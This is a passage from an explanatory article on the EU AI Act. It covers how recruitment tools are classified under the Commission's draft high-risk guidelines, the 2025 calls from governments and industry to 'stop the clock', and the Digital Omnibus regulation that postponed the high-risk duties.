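| Ranks applicants or scores their answers | High-risk | Evaluates candidates and affects who gets an interview |
| Searches professional networks and CV databases and produces a shortlist | High-risk | Filters people before a recruiter sees them |
| Writes a job description from tasks and skills that a recruiter has set | Exempt | Narrow procedural task |
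| Writes a job description and chooses the required qualifications itself | High-risk | Affects applicants' chances |
| Organises CVs in a database that recruiters can search | Exempt | Limited function with no material effect on selection |
| Checks a professional licence against an official register | Exempt | Only confirms a fact |
| Looks for bias in past hiring decisions, using anonymised data | Exempt | Examines finished decisions and profiles nobody |
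| Looks for unusual hiring decisions and evaluates the recruiters who made them | High-risk | Profiles the recruiters |
| Helps a candidate adapt a CV to a vacancy | Outside Annex III | The candidate controls it, not the employer |

McCann FitzGerald's *Employment Spotlight*, a law firm's guide for employers, reduces this to a rule of thumb. A system that materially influences someone's career, livelihood or rights is probably high-risk, while one that only handles logistics, provides information or reviews past decisions probably isn't. The rule is right for most of the table, but it doesn't settle the case of the sortable CVs because it relies on the same word, "materially".

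The draft doesn't quite settle that case either. It exempts a searchable CV database and treats a tool that produces a shortlist as high-risk, but a recruiter can get a shortlist by sorting a database. The Commission denies the exemption for narrow procedural tasks to any system that scores or ranks its input, or labels it as more or less useful. It also says that a tool evaluates candidates if it "appreciably influences" the decision, but "appreciably" is vague, like the adverb it replaces. A cautious developer would let recruiters search by keyword and would not order the results by suitability. It remains arguable whether a tool that sorts by a plain fact, such as years of experience, is exempt.

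The Commission is also inconsistent about why the simple reformatting tool escapes the high-risk requirements. In one paragraph it treats format conversion as a preparatory task, which falls under point (d) of Article 6(3). In the example of the CV database, it describes a "narrow procedural" task, which falls under point (a), but cites point (d). Elsewhere it writes that tools which merely present facts may fall outside Annex III altogether. The tool escapes the requirements on any of these readings, but a provider has to name the exemption it relies on, and doesn't need to register at all if its tool is outside Annex III.

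A larger problem arises when the two products work together. The Commission wants authorities to assess connected components as a whole, so that companies can't avoid the rules by splitting a high-risk system into harmless-looking parts. If the company sells the reformatter and the ranking software as one package, the reformatter loses its exemption. That is sensible, but the draft goes further. It exempts a procedural tool linked to a high-risk system only if the tool is genuinely separable and does not "structure or feed outputs" that materially influence an individual case. Read literally, this could catch an independent file converter whose customers pass the results to someone else's ranking software, perhaps without the converter's developer knowing.

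### Chatbots and products

General-purpose systems such as chatbots are even harder to classify, because users can ask them to do almost anything, including ranking CVs. Under the draft, a system is high-risk if its provider presents it as suitable for all kinds of work without consistently excluding high-risk uses, because those uses then count as part of its intended purpose. Excluding them in the terms of service is not enough if the provider's advertising shows a recruiter using the chatbot to choose candidates.

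Responsibility can also pass to the customer. If an employer sets up a chatbot to rank job applicants when its provider has clearly excluded recruitment, the employer has changed the intended purpose. The employer then becomes the provider of a high-risk system and takes on the provider's duties. Small companies are the most likely to do this without noticing, since they can now build such a tool in an afternoon by writing instructions for a chatbot.

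The draft is also strict on the product route. SRD Rechtsanwälte's *High-Risk AI under the EU AI Act* explains that the draft includes systems not designed for safety if their failure would endanger health, safety or property. Software that adjusts a machine's speed to save electricity could therefore be a safety component if a fault might injure the operator. Osborne Clarke's *European Commission publishes draft AI Act guidelines on high-risk classification* (2026) warns that the draft covers more AI in regulated products than businesses may have assumed, and that the exemptions for listed uses may be narrower than many providers expect.

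The Commission has a good legal argument for reading the exemptions narrowly, because they are exceptions to rules that protect fundamental rights. But this reading fits poorly with the Action Plan's promise of simplification, because the draft makes the Act easier to understand but also more demanding than some companies had hoped. The guidelines are not binding, so a company can still defend a different reading of Article 6, which only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret authoritatively.

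An overview by the law firm Mayer Brown (2026) still listed the high-risk guidelines as a draft on 30 July 2026, ten days after the Commission adopted the final version of its separate guidelines on transparency. The Commission plans to adopt the high-risk guidelines by the end of 2026, according to *EU AI Act High-Risk Classification 2026*, a guide by Secure Privacy, which sells compliance software. If it does, companies will have about eleven months to apply them before the duties for listed uses begin on 2 December 2027, compared with six months under the original timetable.

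## The calls to stop the clock

By June 2025 several governments and much of the technology industry doubted that the standards and guidance would be ready in time, and they asked the EU to postpone the Act's deadlines. These requests were all called "stop the clock", but the proposed delays differed in length, conditions and scope.

### What the phrase means

Stopping the clock, or pausing a law, means amending it so that its duties begin to apply later, without changing the duties. A grace period leaves the application date unchanged, but authorities don't punish breaches for a time. A company selling software that ranks job applicants, for example, would be acting legally during a pause even if it hadn't met the high-risk requirements. During a grace period it would be breaking the law without risking a fine, and a careful customer might refuse to buy from it.

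Simplification changes or clarifies the duties to reduce paperwork and overlap, while repeal removes them. In *Should the EU Pause its AI Act?*, Erixon argued for cancelling the Act and presenting a better one, but few of those who asked for a pause in 2025 went that far.

The phrase "stop the clock" came from sustainability law. In April 2025 the EU adopted a directive that postponed parts of two laws, one on companies' sustainability reports and one on their duty to check supply chains for abuses. Inside Global Tech's *European Commission hints at delaying the AI Act* (2025) describes this as one of the fastest EU legislative procedures ever, taking under seven weeks from proposal to publication. The directive changed only the dates, but the Commission had also proposed cutting the duties in the same package. Companies saw the directive as a quick way to get more time, while civil society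 groups saw it as a first step towards weaker rules.

### Who asked for what

In May, news reports suggested that the Commission was considering a pause. In *The European Commission considers pause on AI Act's entry into application* (2025), the law firm DLA Piper expected a pause to affect mainly the obligations that would apply from August 2026, including those for high-risk systems. It stressed that nobody had formally proposed one.

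Poland, which chaired the Council's meetings in the first half of 2025, brought the idea to ministers in a note of 2 June, *Outcomes of the discussions on simplification activities in the digital field* (Council of the EU, 2025). The note lists ways to simplify digital law, including reusing the sustainability mechanism and postponing application dates "if compliance tools like standards are not available", both in the AI Act and in the Cyber Resilience Act, a law on the security of digital products. *Poland puts pausing enforcement of the AI Act on EU ministers' table* (Bertuzzi, 2025) reported this as a Polish proposal, but Poland presented it in the note as an idea from stakeholders. The 13 organisations Poland had invited to a round table on the subject in April were all industry associations or alliances.

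Poland made its own view clear on 6 June, when the ministers met in Luxembourg. Dariusz Standerski, its deputy minister for digital affairs, promoted the mechanism in public session, according to Agence Europe's *Henna Virkkunen does not rule out delay in implementation*. Virkkunen told the ministers that if standards and guidelines were late, "we should not rule out postponing some parts of the AI Act". The Czech deputy minister wanted to postpone everything that did not yet apply by two years. Spain's minister, Óscar López, supported simplification but opposed a pause: "It's not about stopping any clock, it's about synchronizing our clocks." Andrews reports these exchanges in *Support for AI Act pause grows but parameters still unclear*. Bertuzzi (2025) explained in *EU countries asked for their wish-list for 'simplification' of digital rules* that most governments stayed silent because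 they had not had time to agree on a position.

Standerski set out his conditions a few days later in an interview with MLex, published as Bertuzzi (2025), *EU AI models rules should be delayed if code not ready*. He wanted to delay rules only where the tools for complying with them were missing. Those tools included the Code of Practice, so his pause could cover general-purpose models, whereas the Commission's internal discussions had so far concerned only high-risk systems.

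Standerski admitted that the timing was a problem. The duties for general-purpose models would begin on 2 August, and the Commission did not plan to propose amendments until the last quarter of the year. Inside Global Tech calculated that even an emergency law would have needed a deal between Parliament and the Council before 10 July, because Parliament was about to break for the summer. Standerski therefore suggested an informal agreement that the Commission would not sue member states for failing to implement the rules. This would have done little for the companies, since the Commission itself supervises general-purpose models.

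Ulf Kristersson, Sweden's prime minister, was the first head of government to call for a pause, according to Privacy Daily's *Sweden Confirms Push for AI Act Pause; EC Hints at Simplifying Measure*. He told the Swedish parliament it was "confusing" for the Act to take effect without common standards. He also worried that Europe would fall behind and that some applications would not reach its market, BetaNews reported in *EU urged to pause rollout of new AI rules*. His office confirmed that he would raise a pause at the European Council, the summit of EU leaders, on 26 and 27 June.

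It is less clear what Kristersson asked for there. Riksdagen's *Uppteckningar vid EU-nämndens sammanträden* (2025) records that Jessica Rosencrantz, Sweden's EU minister, told the parliament's EU committee on 30 June that he had raised the AI rules and the need to get common standards in place, which is not quite a request for a pause. In July Kristersson wrote to von der Leyen to ask for a grace period, according to MLex's *Sweden has wishlist for EU digital, AI laws simplification package* (2025).

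As the summit opened, CCIA Europe, a trade association whose members include Alphabet, Meta and Apple, urged the leaders to postpone the Act "until all missing elements are in place". Its request explicitly covered the rules for general-purpose models, which were due to apply in five weeks.

European companies made the same demand on 3 July. Their letter, posted on the website of the EU AI Champions Initiative, a group led by the investment firm General Catalyst, asks for a two-year "clock-stop" on the duties for high-risk systems and general-purpose models. Kroet (2025), in *Europe's top CEOs call for Commission to slow down on AI Act*, counted more than 40 companies, and RCR Wireless' *Major European enterprises urge EU to ‘stop the clock’ on AI Act* listed 50 names, but the version on the initiative's website has 58 signatories, so some probably joined later. The signatories include the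 leaders of Airbus, ASML, BNP Paribas, Mercedes-Benz and the model developer Mistral, as well as several associations. Kroet also lists Siemens, but the signatory was Siemens Energy, a separate company.

| Who and when | Request or position | Duties concerned |
|---|---|---|
| Commission, according to reports in May | Considering a postponement | Mainly high-risk |
| Poland, June | Delay where standards or the Code are missing | Both |
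| Czech Republic, 6 June | Two-year delay of all duties not yet applying | Both |
| Virkkunen, 6 June | Would not rule out postponing "some parts" | Not specified |
| Kristersson, late June | Pause because common standards are missing | Not specified, but the reason fits only high-risk |
| CCIA Europe, 26 June | Pause until the framework is complete | Both |
| Company leaders, 3 July | Two-year delay | Both |

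Supporters of a pause argued that companies needed standards and guidance to comply, that these would not be ready in time, and that applying the duties anyway would hold back products and investment. Opponents disputed the first and third claims, and also denied that a pause was the right response to the delays.

### Do companies need the standards?

Harmonised standards are voluntary, so a provider of a high-risk system can comply without them. López pointed out that the Act also helps companies through regulatory sandboxes, where they try out systems under an authority's supervision.

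But a company that works without a standard has to guess what a regulator will accept. A large manufacturer can pay lawyers and engineers to make that guess, but a company with ten employees may not be able to afford them. For some biometric systems, the missing standards also affect who may do the assessment. Under Article 43 of the Act, a provider that has applied harmonised standards may assess such a system itself. If neither standards nor common specifications exist, an outside body has to do the assessment, and national authorities must first approve that body. The first premise is therefore strong for high-risk systems, even though no company is legally obliged to use a standard.

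The case for a pause is much weaker for general-purpose models, whose duties did not depend on harmonised standards. CCIA Europe wanted a pause for as long as "necessary standards remain unavailable or delayed", but in June model providers lacked the Code and the Commission's guidelines, and both came out in July. The remaining complaint was short notice, but the year without fines already gave these providers, in effect, a grace period.

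Uuk, the editor of the newsletter, and Sten Tamkivi, a partner at the venture fund Plural, estimated in *The EU should cut actual red tape, not AI safeguards* (2025) that about ten companies worldwide build models subject to the safety and security requirements. These companies have ample resources, and the leading ones had made voluntary safety commitments at the summits in Britain in 2023 and Seoul in 2024. Uuk and Tamkivi were arguing against weakening the Code, but their reasoning also counts against pausing the safety duties. It doesn't extend to the lighter duties on documentation and copyright, which bind smaller developers too. One such developer, the German image-model company Black Forest Labs, signed the leaders' letter.

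### How late were the standards and the authorities?

The second premise was correct for high-risk systems, because their technical standards were late. The European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC had missed their deadline of 30 April 2025. By June, the law firm DLA Piper expected the standards well into 2026, which would leave companies little time before the rules for these systems were due to apply in August of that year. In an article with Kai Zenner, an adviser to a German member of the European Parliament, Sebastian Hallensleben, who chaired the committee drafting the standards, agreed that they needed a lot more work. Denmark, which had taken over the Council presidency, confirmed the delay in a discussion note in September, according to Agence Europe's *EU27 remain divided over potential postponement of implementation of AI Act*.

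National governments were behind as well. They had until 2 August 2025 to name the authorities that would enforce the Act, but Andrews reported that some countries still had no lead regulator in June. Standerski said that digital regulators everywhere, including the AI Office, were short of resources. The European Parliament and Council later wrote in the recitals of Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 that late standards and delays in setting up national supervision and conformity assessment had made compliance more burdensome than expected.

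On 9 July, 43 organisations and nine individual experts opposed a pause in a letter to the Commission, *Open Joint Letter against the Delaying and Reopening of the AI Act* (2025), published by EDRi, a network of digital rights groups. They called it regrettable that industry wanted a pause because of missing standards when industry actors were "mainly responsible for delaying this process". The letter cites an investigation into corporate influence on the standards but gives no direct evidence that companies delayed them. Companies do have many experts on the drafting committee, though, and a conditional pause would give them a reason not to hurry. Standerski, who favoured conditions, recognised this danger. He described one camp that feared a conditional date would never arrive and another that expected a fixed six-month delay to change nothing.

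### Would a pause help investment?

Supporters of a pause often spoke of lost investment but offered few figures. CCIA Europe warned that a rushed start could endanger a €3.4 trillion boost to the EU economy by 2030. That number is the Commission's projection of the gains from AI as a whole, so it doesn't show how much the Act, or the lack of standards, would cost. Kristersson's fear that some products would not reach Europe was plausible, because a company unsure whether its product is legal may launch it elsewhere first. But neither he nor the company leaders estimated how often this would happen.

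Uuk and Tamkivi blamed obstacles other than the AI Act for Europe's weakness in technology. They wrote that starting a company in Estonia takes ten minutes online and costs about €200, while a founder in Belgium pays more than €1,000 in notary fees and may wait weeks. Delaying the Act would not change that. Their comparison supports the view that the Act is not the main problem, but it can't show that the Act does no harm.

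A pause could also deter investment by making the law less predictable. Virkkunen told ministers that the discussion had already created "much uncertainty" and made companies less willing to take part in the preparations. Zenner told Andrews that the worst outcome would be for the EU to appear to abandon its plans after a little opposition. A company that hired compliance staff in 2024 would also have spent money earlier than a competitor that bet on a delay.

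Supporters of a pause could reply that this work would keep its value, since the duties would still apply afterwards. When the Commission later proposed a delay, the Confederation of Swedish Enterprise (2025) welcomed it but advised companies to continue, because those that had mapped their AI systems would be best prepared. This addresses the objection that the work would be wasted, but not the complaint that a delay rewards competitors who waited.

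Regulators could also have shown leniency without any change in the law. Eduardo Ustaran, a privacy lawyer at Hogan Lovells, recalled that data protection authorities did not immediately pursue companies after the two Schrems court judgments upset the rules for sending personal data abroad. But companies would have had to trust each authority to be patient.

### The risk of reopening the law

Someone who accepted all three premises could still oppose a pause because of what might follow. Once the Commission proposes an amendment to move the dates, Parliament and the Council can change other articles too. EDRi and its co-signatories feared that even "targeted changes" to the AI Act would reduce people's rights. They pointed to the sustainability package, which in their view had greatly weakened the laws it was meant to simplify. The company leaders gave them some reason for this fear, since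 they wanted a two-year pause partly to allow "further simplification of the new rules".

The sustainability case also shows that lawmakers can quickly change a law's dates without changing the rest of it. Whether they would change only the dates in the AI Act was a political question, and the Commission was already planning a wider package on digital law.

In *Don't abandon our values*, Zenner and Hallensleben opposed a long suspension because it would prolong uncertainty and look like submission to Washington, but they thought that a few more months to prepare for the high-risk duties "might even be imperative". They wanted the EU to use the time to combine its help for small companies and to consider a central enforcement agency. Michael McNamara, an Irish member of the European Parliament, also considered a delay acceptable, but warned that a long one would deprive the law of the momentum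 it needed. A short delay to the high-risk duties fits the evidence better than a blanket pause or no pause, because the standards were late only for high-risk systems. But until those duties apply, someone whom a recruitment system unfairly rejects cannot rely on the Act's safeguards.

### The Commission's refusal

The Commission answered the company leaders on 4 July. "There is no stop the clock, there is no grace period," Regnier told reporters, adding that there was no pause either, the IAPP reported. He said the legal deadlines were binding.

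Regnier's statement settled only that the general-purpose duties would begin on 2 August, as the law required. Another spokesperson said that "all options remain open" for the simplification package due later in the year, which left room to postpone the high-risk duties. Civil society groups evidently thought a delay was still possible, since they sent their letter against one five days after Regnier spoke.

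The governments still disagreed in the autumn. Poland asked for a grace period that would delay penalties for high-risk systems, according to CADE's *Poland seeks delay of EU AI Act penalties for high-risk systems*. Denmark preferred a pause. Its digital minister, Caroline Stage Olsen, said on 10 October that companies lacked the right standards and guidelines, and asked what the point was if they could not comply. Agence Europe reported her remarks in *Danish Presidency of Council of EU still pushing for regulatory pause*.

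### The Digital Omnibus on AI

On 19 November 2025 the European Commission proposed the pause it had refused in July, but only for the rules on high-risk systems. Its *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2025), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, would have delayed these rules by up to 16 months and made their start depend on whether standards and other support were available. This was close to the conditional delay Poland had wanted.

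Parliament preferred fixed dates. It adopted its position on 26 March 2026 by 569 votes to 45, with 23 abstentions, and argued that companies needed predictability, according to PubAffairs Bruxelles' *Artificial Intelligence Act*. Fixed dates also remove the incentive to delay the standards, because the duties will begin whether or not the standards are finished. But the EU could face the same problem again if the drafters miss another deadline.

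Negotiators for Parliament and the Council reached a provisional agreement in May. Parliament adopted the final text on 16 June and the Council on 29 June. Garrigues' *The AI Digital Omnibus Regulation has been published* confirms that the regulation appeared in the Official Journal on 24 July and entered into force on 27 July, six days before the high-risk duties would have begun.

The duties for the uses listed in Annex III now apply from 2 December 2027, 16 months later than planned. Those for high-risk AI in regulated products apply from 2 August 2028, a 12-month delay. Both delays are shorter than the two years the company leaders had requested, and the date for general-purpose models did not change.

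The way the dates changed supports the warning about uncertainty. For more than a year after the first reports, companies could not be sure when the high-risk duties would begin. Those that followed the usual legal advice prepared for August 2026 and learned only weeks before then that the new dates were final.

The fear of wider changes was also partly justified. In the same regulation, the European Parliament and Council relaxed the AI literacy duty, so companies must support their staff's knowledge of AI but no longer have to ensure that it is sufficient. They narrowed the definition of a safety component, so software meant only to improve performance or convenience no longer counts as having a safety function. They also simplified registration for systems exempted under Article 6(3).

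Other amendments made the Act stricter. Lawmakers banned AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material or sexual images of real people without their consent, including systems whose providers fail to take reasonable precautions against such use. They also extended the AI Office's supervision to more systems built on general-purpose models.
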